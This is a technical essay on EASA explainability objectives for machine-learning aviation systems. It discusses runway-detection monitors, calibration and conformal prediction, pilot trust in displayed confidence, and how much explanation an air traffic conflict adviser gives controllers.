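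A third possibility is a different algorithm. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system whose monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the centreline, if conventional image processing and the network place the line in different positions, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers didn't trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety, but Cima and colleagues treat detection of unfamiliar inputs as essential to the safety argument. They want a high assurance level for the network, the tracking software and this monitor together.

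They doubt that monitors can substitute for assuring the network itself. Stopping is a reasonable response to an alert on a taxiway, but it may not be on a runway and is impossible in the air. A monitor that can recognise every wrong output may have to be as complex as the network, and the developer would then probably do better to put that effort into the network. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, without making them less frequent.

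For some systems, developers can find the network's errors in advance. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied collision avoidance systems in which a network replaces a huge table of recommended manoeuvres. They ran the network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table, the safety net. In the best configurations, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the safety net supplied the rest. For the horizontal version, the network and safety net together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table and correct at every point of its grid.

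The guarantee covers only the grid points, and real aircraft also fly between them. It also requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Nobody has a table of correct corners for every possible runway image, so safety nets don't work for the landing display.

EXP-06 is much easier to meet when conventional software can check the output, as it can for the conflict adviser, even though the adviser's task has no single right answer. The software can take the proposed turn, project the paths of all the aircraft and check that they keep the minimum separation before the controller gives the instruction. This tests the property that matters most, but it doesn't show that the proposal is the best one, and the projection depends on the forecast wind and on pilots following their plans.

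### How often the flag would be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. At one image a second, it means

$$3600\times 0.01 = 36$$

false flags an hour. If images were independent, a two-minute approach would have a 70% chance of at least one.

Most flags could also be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 really is outside the ODD and the monitor detects 95% of those. The probability that a flagged image is outside is then

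$$\frac{0.95\times 0.001}{0.95\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 0.09$$

or about one in eleven. A pilot who learned this from experience would have good reason to ignore the flag.

To reduce false alerts, the system could alert the pilot only after three flags in a row, but successive images show nearly the same scene, so false flags may not be independent. If they were, three consecutive false flags would have a probability of one in a million, and the pilot would get a false alert about once every 280 hours. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network error, and the distinction also applies to flags. An error may be isolated and disappear when a single pixel changes, or it may come from a whole region of conditions with little training data, in which case the next image will probably be wrong as well.

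Let $q$ be the probability that a false flag is followed by another on the next image. The number of false alerts an hour, when the monitor waits for $k$ flags in a row, is

$$3600\times 0.01\times(1-q)\,q^{\,k-1}$$

With $q=0.8$ and $k=3$, this is 4.6 an hour, or one every 13 minutes. That is lower than 36 an hour, but over a thousand times the rate calculated for independent images. Waiting for ten flags reduces it to about one an hour, but by the tenth flag an aircraft at 40 metres a second has flown 400 metres with doubtful guidance.

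The average false-alert rate can also hide large differences between conditions. A monitor could wrongly flag 15% of images in the haziest twentieth of permitted approaches and under 0.3% in the rest, and its overall rate would still be 1%. Most pilots would rarely see a false alert, but those who regularly fly into a hazy airport would see them often. An applicant should measure false alerts per approach, on continuous recordings, and break the results down by condition, because a per-image rate from a shuffled test set gives little indication of what pilots would experience.

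### From the flag to the pilot

In EASA's runway use case, the system disables its outputs when it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates high uncertainty. This is safe for a display used in daylight and good visibility, because the pilot can look out of the window. But with a 1% false-alarm rate and no waiting period, the guidance would disappear 36 times an hour. Losing it close to the ground would be much more serious if an autopilot were following it.

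EXP-18 is one of two objectives that cover what the end user needs. Under it, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible outputs of ODD monitoring and confidence monitoring. For the runway display, a procedure might tell the pilot to continue by eye if the guidance disappears and to go around if the runway isn't in sight. Training should also make clear that something can be wrong even when a monitor gives no alert. EXP-18 doesn't mention the output monitor from EXP-06, so an applicant that followed its wording exactly could leave pilots without a procedure for when the camera and satellite distances disagree.

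*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible starting point for such procedures. In its framework, developers write step-by-step operational scenarios before they define the ODD. Some of these scenarios must cover the system outside its designed conditions and include the fallback measures. A developer who does this early will find out whether the pilot can do anything useful when the flag appears.

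Under objective EXP-19, the end user should get information on unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA addresses this objective for the runway display even though it classes the display as Level 1A, where it expects no special explanations for the pilot. The objective doesn't specify how prominent the information should be. On large aeroplanes, an existing rule, CS 25.1322, ranks crew alerts by how quickly the crew must respond. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

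| Alert | Awareness and response | Colour | Possible use for runway guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate response | Red | An autopilot is following guidance that has become unreliable close to the ground |
| Caution | Immediate awareness, response can follow | Amber or yellow | Guidance fails early in an approach while the pilot is using it |
| Advisory | Awareness, and a response may follow | Any except red or green | Guidance is unavailable before the approach begins |

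The same monitor flag can therefore need a different alert depending on the phase of flight and on who or what is using the guidance. Warnings and cautions must also attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound, and designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. At 4.6 false alerts an hour, a pilot would hear a false caution on about one approach in seven. That rate is hard to reconcile with the rule on false alerts, so a designer might limit the monitor to an advisory or require confirmation from a second sensor before any alert sounds.

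The landing system in EASA's use case is for general aviation, so CS 25.1322 wouldn't apply to it directly, and it doesn't apply to a controller's workstation either. The regulation's ranking of alerts still helps decide how much a flag should interrupt someone. For example, if a controller hasn't yet acted on the adviser's proposal, a note beside the proposal that traffic is heavier than in any test may be enough.

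### Whether a monitor explains anything

A flag does not meet EASA's definition of an explanation, because it gives the pilot a reason to distrust the displayed distance but no information on how the network produced it. The monitor may not use the network at all. The brightness and contrast check, for example, would return the same result if the developer replaced the network with a different one.

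Cima and colleagues argue for a wider view, in which the link between operational and training data "provides the explanation for the system performance". If someone asks why the runway network should be accurate on today's approach, "because it was accurate on thousands of similar ones" is a fair answer, and the monitor checks whether today's approach is in fact similar. But this only explains why to expect good results in general. The same answer would be true on the runway with mislabelled shoulders, even though the distance would still be wrong.

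How much a user can learn from a monitor also depends on its design. A pilot who reads "Contrast below tested range" can check the cause by looking outside, and can infer that the guidance may come back when the haze clears. A Mahalanobis distance over 128 internal values may detect more, but it doesn't show what is unusual in terms a pilot would recognise. A designer who wants both sensitivity and an explanation could use the distance to decide when to raise the flag, and the range checks to supply a reason when one of them also fails.

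EASA's guidance on teamwork between people and AI cites EXP-05 as the objective that covers the reasons a system gives for a proposal. This is almost certainly a numbering mistake, since EXP-05 concerns only inputs.

Investigators can learn more from a monitor than pilots can. If the feature-based monitor had recorded a flag during the approach to the runway with shoulders, missing training images would be a more likely cause of the error than wrong labels. Shoulders that labellers had marked as runway would have resembled the training data, so they would have been less likely to raise a flag. The investigator would still have to check the training set. For the pilot, the monitor is more of a status indicator, like a fuel gauge. It is worth having, but an applicant shouldn't count it as one of its explanation methods under EXP-03.

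## Telling the user how confident the system is

The network's accuracy can vary between images inside the ODD. It might place a runway corner to within one pixel in clear light but be off by five pixels in permitted haze. The monitor of operating conditions would not raise a flag on either approach, because both are within the ODD. A confidence indication should therefore distinguish the good estimate from the doubtful one.

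### The two objectives

Under EXP-04, the applicant designs the system so that it can indicate the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent's output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". Under EXP-07, the system can also monitor whether this confidence stays within a specified operational level. For the runway display, the quantified uncertainty could be a standard deviation that the network predicts for each corner. A measurement could be how far the four corners deviate from the runway's known shape. The EXP-07 monitor might blank the guidance whenever the standard deviation of the distance exceeds 100 metres.

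Both objectives are on the development side of EASA's framework. Cima and colleagues also place uncertainty estimation under safety assessment rather than explainability. The link to the end user is in the anticipated MOC for EXP-07, where EASA wants the indication to be part of the explanations "as needed". An applicant could therefore compute a confidence level, use it inside the software, record it and never show it to a pilot. That may be reasonable for a Level 1A display, but the pilot then couldn't use the confidence level to decide how closely to check the guidance.

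The objectives also concern the output of the whole constituent, which here is the aircraft's position. To meet EXP-04, an applicant with excellent uncertainty estimates for the corners must still propagate them through the geometry to the position, which is difficult.

Neither objective explicitly requires the indication to be accurate. Issue 02 does mention calibration in its guidance on surrogate models, learned models that stand in for slower physical simulations. There, EASA considers a model calibrated "if it produces calibrated probabilities", which is circular, and refers the reader to a company's blog post.

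### Why a raw score isn't a probability

To decide whether an image contains a runway, a network typically calculates a number $z$ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Nothing in the formula ties the result to how often the network is right, even though the result looks like a probability. Suppose $z=3$, which gives a score of 0.953. If an engineer doubles all the weights in the last layer, $z$ becomes 6 and the score rises to 0.998. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the network still accepts and rejects the same images, so its accuracy hasn't changed.

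Training often pushes scores in this direction. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by moving the scores closer to 0 or 1, which may not make the network any better on new images.

The score can also measure something other than what the user cares about. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used YOLO object detectors, whose usual confidence score multiplies a score for the presence of an object by a score for its class. They warn that this product often over- or underestimates the true uncertainty. Even a perfect score would only indicate whether a runway is there, and a network can be right about that while placing the runway's corners on the outer edges of the shoulders.

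For the conflict adviser, it is unclear what counts as "right". If the adviser learned from past decisions, a score of 0.4 for turning aircraft A may mean that about 40% of controllers would have chosen that turn. The turn could still be safe, so a controller who read the score as a 60% chance of failure might reject good advice.

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of correct outputs:

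$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{stated confidence}=p)=p$$

The usual measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ outputs into $M$ bins by stated confidence and calculates

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the fraction of them that were correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average stated confidence.

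If a system gives 1,000 outputs, each with a confidence of 95%, and 900 are correct, they all fall in a single bin and the ECE is $|0.90-0.95|=0.05$. There are 100 errors, twice the 50 the user expected. Chance doesn't explain the 50 extra errors, because if errors were independent and the true accuracy were 95%, the number of errors would have a standard deviation of only about 7.

A system can have a low ECE overall and still be poorly calibrated in some conditions. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 outputs had been correct, giving an ECE of zero, but all 500 in clear weather were correct and only 450 of the 500 in haze were. A pilot in haze would face twice the stated error rate. An applicant should measure calibration separately for the conditions that matter, as with false alerts.

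Corner positions and distances are never exactly right, so for them the developer states a region. The 95% regions should contain the true corner 95% of the time. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, point out that regions can pass this test even if their sizes carry no information about which estimates are worse. They therefore also group outputs by stated uncertainty and compare it with the actual errors in each of $B$ groups:

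$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\big|\sqrt{\hat e_b}-\sqrt{\hat v_b}\big|}{\sqrt{\hat v_b}}$$

Here $\hat v_b$ is the average predicted variance in group $b$ and $\hat e_b$ is the average squared error. A value of 0.1 means the stated error sizes are off by 10% on average. In a test where a network located joints such as knees and elbows in photographs of people, its built-in uncertainty estimates scored 0.39, while the estimates that Klushyn and colleagues added to it scored 0.04.

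Calibration alone does not make an indication useful. If the runway guidance is good on 98% of approaches, a display that always shows "98%" is perfectly calibrated but does not help the user tell which approaches have bad guidance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures sharpness, which is how narrow the stated uncertainties are. A good indication is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

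### Ensembles and temperature scaling

An ensemble is a set of networks that a developer trains separately, for example from different random starting weights. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a value $\mu_m$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the ensemble's variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. The first term covers ambiguity that the individual networks have learned to expect, such as a blurred runway edge. The second covers disagreement between them, which tends to grow where training images were scarce.

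Suppose five networks estimate the width of the near end of the runway, each with a standard deviation of one pixel. If their estimates are 30, 30, 31, 29 and 30, the ensemble's standard deviation is 1.2 pixels. If they are 30, 34, 40, 28 and 38, it is 4.7, which is a good reason for the system to withhold the distance. But the networks can also agree on a wrong width, for example if labellers marked paved shoulders as runway and all five networks learned the same mistake.

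Zouzou and colleagues list the computation required as the main drawback of ensembles, since the developer has to train several networks and the aircraft has to run them in real time. Dropout sampling, a related method that needs less computation, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. It still adds computation in flight, and neither method comes with a statistical guarantee.

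Temperature scaling is much simpler. The developer divides $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before squeezing it into a score:

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

and chooses $T$ on labelled images that played no part in training. For the 1,000 outputs above, a score of 0.95 corresponds to $z=2.94$ and the observed 90% to $z=2.20$, so $T$ is about 1.34. The same constant lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.97.

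The method doesn't change the order of the scores, so a doubtful image that scored higher than an easy one still does. A single constant also can't correct both overconfidence in haze and underconfidence in clear light. The method is attractive for aviation because it leaves the network itself unchanged. Klushyn and colleagues use a version for positions, which multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one constant. They note that changing the predictions of a validated network could mean repeating the evaluation or certification.

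### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, $C(X)$, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For the runway distance, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labelled approaches that the network didn't train on, and take one image from each.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the distance on each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
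3. Let $q$ be the error at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable miss rate.
4. In flight, show the estimated distance plus or minus $q$.

With 999 approaches and $\alpha=0.05$, $q$ is the 950th error. If that is 140 metres, every estimate gets a range of ±140 metres. The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is the new image and $Y$ the true distance. It holds for any network, however bad, and for errors of any shape. A bad network simply gets a wide range.

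The proof requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that their probability would be the same in any order. If the new approach is exchangeable with the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th smallest old error is therefore at least 950 in 1,000.

Flights break this assumption easily. Approaches in fog aren't exchangeable with a calibration set from clear days, and neither are approaches to a new airport with unusual markings. A developer who filled the calibration set with many images from each of a few approaches would also break it.

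The guarantee is also an average over inputs. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses the method to predict where a ground vehicle might move while an aircraft is landing, so that the system can warn of a vehicle entering the runway, but notes that the method can't give intervals conditional on a particular input. For instance, if the range contains the true distance on 99% of clear approaches and 59% of hazy ones, and one approach in ten is hazy, the overall coverage is 95%, but a pilot in haze sees the same ±140 metres as a pilot in clear air. A developer can reduce the problem by starting with an uncertainty estimate that already varies with the image and using conformal prediction to scale it.

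### Results on runway images

Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the first stage of a landing system. This stage draws a box around the runway so that later stages can process a smaller image. Cutting off part of the runway is a serious fault because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The researchers trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and tested them on synthetic and real images.

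The detectors scored 97% and 98% on the standard measure, which is based on overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the researchers also required the predicted box to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%. They then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, with a target of containing the runway at least 70% of the time. The measured rates for four versions were between 73.9% and 77.1%, with each side moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average. The rates exceeded the target, probably because the method sets a miss rate of 7.5% for each of the four sides and adds these up as if no two sides ever missed together.

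The experiment supports the method, but 70% is a very low target for a landing system. A smaller $\alpha$ would require larger boxes, which give the later stages a less detailed picture of the runway.

Valentin and colleagues trained networks to predict both the position and the standard deviation of each corner coordinate. On LARD images, their smallest network had an average error of 0.8 pixels and a typical predicted standard deviation of about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If errors are normally distributed, that much overconfidence means that a 95% interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time.

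The researchers also adapted an integrity check from satellite navigation. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all four runway corners, then compares the remaining errors with the stated standard deviations. The four corners supply eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six, so two remain for detecting inconsistencies. When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated these cases from the normal ones. It can't detect errors that fit another possible aircraft position, and it gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated.

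A leftover error of this kind could count as an "actual measurement" under EXP-04, but it still depends on calibration. Valentin and colleagues write that slight underconfidence is safer because it keeps the check sensitive, but their formula implies that it makes the check less sensitive. The check divides squared errors by the stated variance, so increasing every standard deviation by 20% lowers the result by 31%, and the check misses more faults. The larger standard deviations describe the system's uncertainty more accurately to the user and bring false alarms closer to the intended rate, but an applicant should measure how many detections are lost.

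Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work for Airbus, went furthest towards the output that EXP-04 covers. They froze a trained runway network and added a component that predicts an uncertainty ellipse around each corner of the runway. They then converted the ellipses into an uncertainty in the aircraft's position, for software that combines the camera with other sensors. That software gives the camera too much weight if the stated uncertainty is too small. The ellipses were well calibrated, but the position uncertainties were less accurate.

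The researchers give two reasons for this, which the simplified runway geometry from earlier illustrates. First, they treat the conversion from pixels to metres as a straight line, although it is a curve. At 7,200 metres, a 45-metre runway is 10 pixels wide. A straight-line calculation turns a two-pixel error into 1,440 metres either way, but the exact calculation gives 9,000 metres if the network measures 8 pixels and 6,000 if it measures 12. Second, they treat the camera's properties as exact. If its focal length were off by 1%, every distance would be off by 1% too, however accurately the network located the corners.

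The network had a worse problem in fog. It failed in several frames from Charlotte Douglas International Airport, and its stated uncertainties didn't consistently grow. An EXP-07 monitor that relied on them would have missed some of the failures. The calibration data contained no fog, so Klushyn and colleagues call for separate monitoring of the inputs or an independent navigation check.

### The gap to safety targets

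The confidence levels in these experiments are far from the error rates that aviation uses. As with failure-free test hours, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent samples with no errors. One error raises the requirement to about 474,000.

The complete test set of Zouzou and colleagues has 2,315 images. Even if these were independent and a network got all of them right, they would support a claimed error rate no lower than about one in 770, which is not enough to justify displaying "99.999%". An applicant also needs enough samples for each confidence level and each condition it makes such a claim about, since 300,000 images in clear weather don't support a figure in haze.

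Conformal prediction has the same problem. For $\alpha$ equal to one in 100,000, the procedure needs at least 99,999 calibration samples to give a finite range. At that size, $q$ is the largest error in the calibration set, so one mislabelled image could determine the range for every flight. If the developer splits $\alpha$ across the four sides of a box, as Zouzou and colleagues do, the minimum rises to 399,999.

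The network may not have to meet the target alone. If the camera gives a badly wrong distance once in 1,000 approaches, and an independent sensor misses one in 100 of those errors, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 approaches. About 3,000 error-free samples would support the camera's one-in-1,000 rate. The combined figure doesn't hold if a common cause, such as a wrong runway position in the database, affects both the camera and the sensor.

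### What displayed confidence does to pilots

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 85% of the time still doesn't know whether its current diagnosis is correct. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether it helps to show pilots continually updated information about the aid's confidence. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can each cause a stall, and the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make matters worse.

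Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also received updates on its confidence. Pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

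The experiment is good evidence that case-by-case confidence can improve what pilots do, not just how they feel about a system. But the evidence is limited because the 840 approaches came from only 30 pilots, 15 in each group. The experiment also can't show whether pilots need a continuous indication or would do as well with an alert when confidence drops, because the other group had only an average.

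A simple calculation suggests why the updates help. Suppose good advice gains one unit and bad advice costs four. Following advice that is right with probability $p$ then pays off if

$$p-4(1-p)>0$$

which means $p$ above 80%. Let the aid be right 95% of the time in half of all encounters and 75% in the other half. A pilot who knows only the average of 85% follows it every time and gains 0.25 units per encounter. A pilot who can tell the encounters apart follows only the better advice and gains 0.375. But if the display shows 95% for advice that is really right 75% of the time, following it loses 0.25 units on each occasion, and the pilot would do better without the aid.

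*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an icing experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which gives the action to take. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than the pilots without an aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and colleagues concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

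The conflict adviser's "turn A ten degrees right" is a command in this sense, whereas "A and B will pass 3 nautical miles apart" is a status, and the controller has to work out a response. Neither experiment combined a command with a confidence level, so it is unknown whether showing low confidence beside the proposed turn would stop a busy controller from accepting it.

Research on runway networks has advanced much faster than research on the people who would use them. Klushyn, Valentin, Zouzou and their colleagues all tested their uncertainty estimates against images, not by how pilots used them. An applicant would have to run its own trials, particularly with controllers, who took no part in the icing experiments.

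### Numbers, categories and trends

The icing studies didn't compare display formats for confidence, so the following comparison is a judgement based on how each format works.

| Display | Example | Over-reliance is likely when | Disuse is likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Distance 2,400 m ± 160 m" | Precise figures hide poor calibration | The number flickers, or users don't know what it measures |
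| Category | "Confidence: high" | One label covers very different error rates | A cautious threshold marks good outputs as "low" |
| Trend | A line showing the last 30 seconds | A steady line looks reassuring although the output is wrong | Users take random wobble for a fault |

Numbers are most useful in units the user already works with. A controller can do little with "93% confidence". If the adviser shows that two aircraft will pass 6.2 nautical miles apart, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the controller can compare this with the required 5 miles. With normally distributed errors, the chance of falling below 5 is about 7%, so this display gives nearly the same information as "93% confidence", but it also shows how much a slightly larger turn might help. Numbers take time to read, so they are a poor choice in the last seconds before touchdown.

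Categories are faster to read than percentages, and an applicant can check three categories with far less data than a hundred percentages, but the boundaries are hard to set. If "high" begins at 90%, the label covers outputs that are wrong one time in ten and others that are wrong one time in 1,000, and a pilot who mostly sees the better ones will start to treat them all as safe. If "high" begins at 99.9%, pilots may see "low" on most normal approaches and stop looking at the label. The applicant should at least give users the measured error rate for each label during their training.

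EASA's runway use case has the coarsest category display, which hides the guidance when the estimated uncertainty is too high. The pilot doesn't have to interpret anything, but gets no warning that confidence is falling and may reasonably assume that any guidance still visible is fully reliable.

A trend in confidence provides that warning. It suits an approach, where conditions change over minutes and a pilot can prepare to go around while confidence is still acceptable. It is much less useful for a single proposal from the conflict adviser, which may have no earlier confidence values to compare with. Smoothing removes fluctuations but also delays the warning of a real drop, as does waiting for several monitor flags in a row.

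None of these formats protects a user from wrong outputs with high stated confidence. If every high-confidence answer in the simulator sessions is correct, pilots will learn to stop checking, and the trial will look like a success. An applicant should include high-confidence errors in its trials and measure how long pilots take to notice them. Foggy frames like those from Charlotte would be suitable.

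## What an explanation to a pilot or controller must contain

A confidence display can show a controller how often similar proposals are right, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the proposed turn suits the traffic on the screen. For that, the controller needs an explanation of the proposal itself. EASA names five attributes for assessing an explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-14 and EXP-17 cover all of these except timeliness.

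### Which outputs need an explanation, and in what form

Under EXP-10, the applicant characterises the need for explainability of each output that is relevant to the end user's tasks. For the conflict adviser, these outputs are a report that aircraft A and B are in conflict, possibly a ranking of conflicts by urgency, and a proposed turn. A controller can confirm the conflict by looking at the two tracks, so the predicted distance between the aircraft is probably enough explanation. The ranking needs explaining mainly when it puts a distant conflict above a near one. The proposed turn needs the most explanation, because the controller is about to pass it on to a pilot.

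When the adviser lists no conflicts, a controller may read that as a prediction that there are none. The controller would then need to know what the adviser leaves out, such as aircraft that haven't yet entered the sector.

EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for EXP-10, and a list of outputs can't cover everything controllers need, because their needs differ. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on two European research projects on conflict resolution, ARTIMATION and MAHALO, recommends increasing transparency when the system's approach differs from the controller's or when the controller understands it poorly. For example, if the system proposes turning aircraft A, a controller who would have turned aircraft B needs a reason to change plans, whereas one who would also have turned A needs only a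 quick check.

EXP-11 covers the form of explanations, which should be clear and unambiguous. In the MOC, EASA wants the user to perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be better able to carry out the intended action. For an aircraft on heading 350, for example, "right 10" would be ambiguous because it could mean a ten-degree turn to heading 360 or a twenty-degree turn to heading 010.

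*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined trial by the British research programme Project Bluebird, adds the requirement that the adviser's wording match the standard phrases that controllers speak over the radio and pilots read back. Otherwise, the controller has to translate the advice before giving the instruction, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely.

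### Six possible ingredients

The most important criterion, in EXP-12, is that an explanation is relevant if the receiver can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. In the MOC, EASA lists six things that an explanation could contain. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Ingredient | What it covers | Example for the conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
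| Goals | The aim behind the decision or action | Keep A and B at least 5 nautical miles (NM) apart |
| Historical perspective | The assumptions and context of the system's training | Trained on conflicts between airliners in this sector |
| Usual way of reasoning | The logic of the inference, or the steps and the weight of each factor | Closing speed counted for more than distance from the sector boundary |
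| Contextual elements | What the system selected and analysed in this situation | Took account of B, C and a closed military area, but not of storms |
| Strategy | Trade-offs between operational needs, economic needs and risk | Accepted a slightly longer route for a wider margin |
| Sources | Where the data came from | Radar positions and the 06:00 wind forecast |

EASA shows why the last item matters with the example of two pilots who judge the weather from different sources, whose values and reliability may differ. The pilots could disagree about a diversion without realising that they are looking at different data.

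The list gives examples of what an explanation might contain, so an applicant can leave items out. The training context, for instance, is the same for every proposal and fits better in a manual than on a radar screen. The item on the usual way of reasoning depends most on insight into the network. For a neural network, showing "the weight given to each factor" generally means showing attribution scores, and the evidence that those scores are faithful is poor.

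Strategy can also be hard to explain, because designers may have set the trade-off behind it long before the flight. In the Project Bluebird case study, the agent learns by reinforcement, with a reward that combines keeping aircraft on route, keeping them apart and avoiding excessive instructions. According to the case study, if the agent recommends an unnecessarily sharp turn, the cause may be how its designers weighted those aims rather than the current traffic.

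The list also omits the predicted results of the proposed action and of the alternatives. A controller deciding whether to turn aircraft A will probably want to know first how far apart the two aircraft will pass, and then what would happen if B turned instead.

### One proposal at three levels of detail

Suppose A is flying north and B is flying west, at the same altitude and both at 480 knots, or 8 NM a minute. B is 24 NM to the east of A and 28.2 NM to the north. If neither aircraft turns, their closest distance is

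$$d=\frac{|x\,v_y-y\,v_x|}{\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}}$$

where $(x,y)$ is B's position relative to A and $(v_x,v_y)$ is B's velocity relative to A. With $(24,\,28.2)$ and $(-8,\,-8)$, this gives 3.0 NM, a little over three minutes from now. The adviser proposes turning A ten degrees to the right, which changes the relative velocity to about $(-9.39,\,-7.88)$ and the closest distance to 6.2 NM. Every minute of delay costs about 1 NM of this, so the controller has about 70 seconds before the turn stops being enough to keep the required 5 NM.

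The adviser could explain its proposal at three levels of detail, each including the text of the one before.

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Brief | Turn A right 10 degrees. A passes behind B at 6.2 NM. Without the turn: 3.0 NM. |
| Medium | Turn within 70 seconds. Turning B right 10 degrees instead would bring B within 4 NM of C. A's new track stays at least 10 NM from all aircraft except B. |
| Full | The turn adds less than 1 NM to A's flight. Assumes that A and B keep their present speed and level. Positions from radar, wind from the 06:00 forecast. Chosen for the smallest extra distance among the safe options. Trained on conflicts between airliners in this sector. |

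The brief version lets the controller judge whether the turn solves the conflict between A and B, because 6.2 is more than 5 and 3.0 is not. It doesn't help the controller judge whether the turn creates a new conflict. A controller who already has the rest of the traffic in mind can judge that without help, so the brief version may well meet the criterion for them. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly think that showing the separation a proposal aims for would be enough when time is short.

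The medium version also works for a controller who was about to turn B. It gives a specific objection to that plan, which the controller can check by finding C on the screen. I expect most disagreements to depend on something at this level of detail.

The full version takes longer to read, but one line, the assumption that B keeps its level, could overturn the proposal. If the controller has just cleared B to descend, that assumption is false and the 6.2 NM figure is no longer valid. Most of the other lines wouldn't change anyone's decision. At four words a second, the three parts together take over 20 seconds to read. In that time, the aircraft lose about 0.4 NM of separation and the controller isn't watching other traffic. The best design would probably add an assumption to the brief version whenever the system has data suggesting that the assumption may be false, and leave the rest for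 a quiet moment.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes a similar division for a different agent. It describes a timeline on which controllers can scroll through each conflict, the strategy the agent selected and the changes to its plan. The designers intend the timeline for reviewing training scenarios, because that much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work.

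### Who chooses the level

Under EXP-13, the applicant defines the level of abstraction, considering the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. EASA defines this term as the degree of detail, but in ordinary usage a more abstract explanation has less detail, so a specification that calls for a "high level of abstraction" could produce either a detailed explanation or a brief one. Writing down the actual text, as in the table above, is safer.

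A long explanation may improve understanding but takes effort to absorb, and a very short one may leave the user puzzled. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, and everyone to need less when time is short.

A runway assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain shows how designers can turn this into a specification. It proposes the order in which aircraft land and take off. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, set four levels of detail, each with a limit on how long it should take to absorb:

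- an overview of expected traffic, in under 5 seconds
- the proposed change and its main reason, in under 10 seconds
- the complete data behind the change, in under a minute
- a log of all changes for later review, in 1 to 5 minutes.

Controllers hover over an aircraft's position in the sequence to see a short reason for it, and click for more detail. The team started from a six-level military scheme and dropped levels that controllers found unnecessary. The time limits are useful because a tester can check them with a stopwatch. But the early sessions used simple prototypes and don't show how controllers would cope in heavy traffic.

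EXP-14 adds that users should be able to customise the level of detail "where a customisation capability is available", so an applicant can avoid the objective by not offering that capability. EASA describes three approaches in the MOC. In one, the user chooses a setting in advance. In the other two, which aren't really customisation by the user, the designer sets a default or the system adapts to the context within limits fixed by the design.

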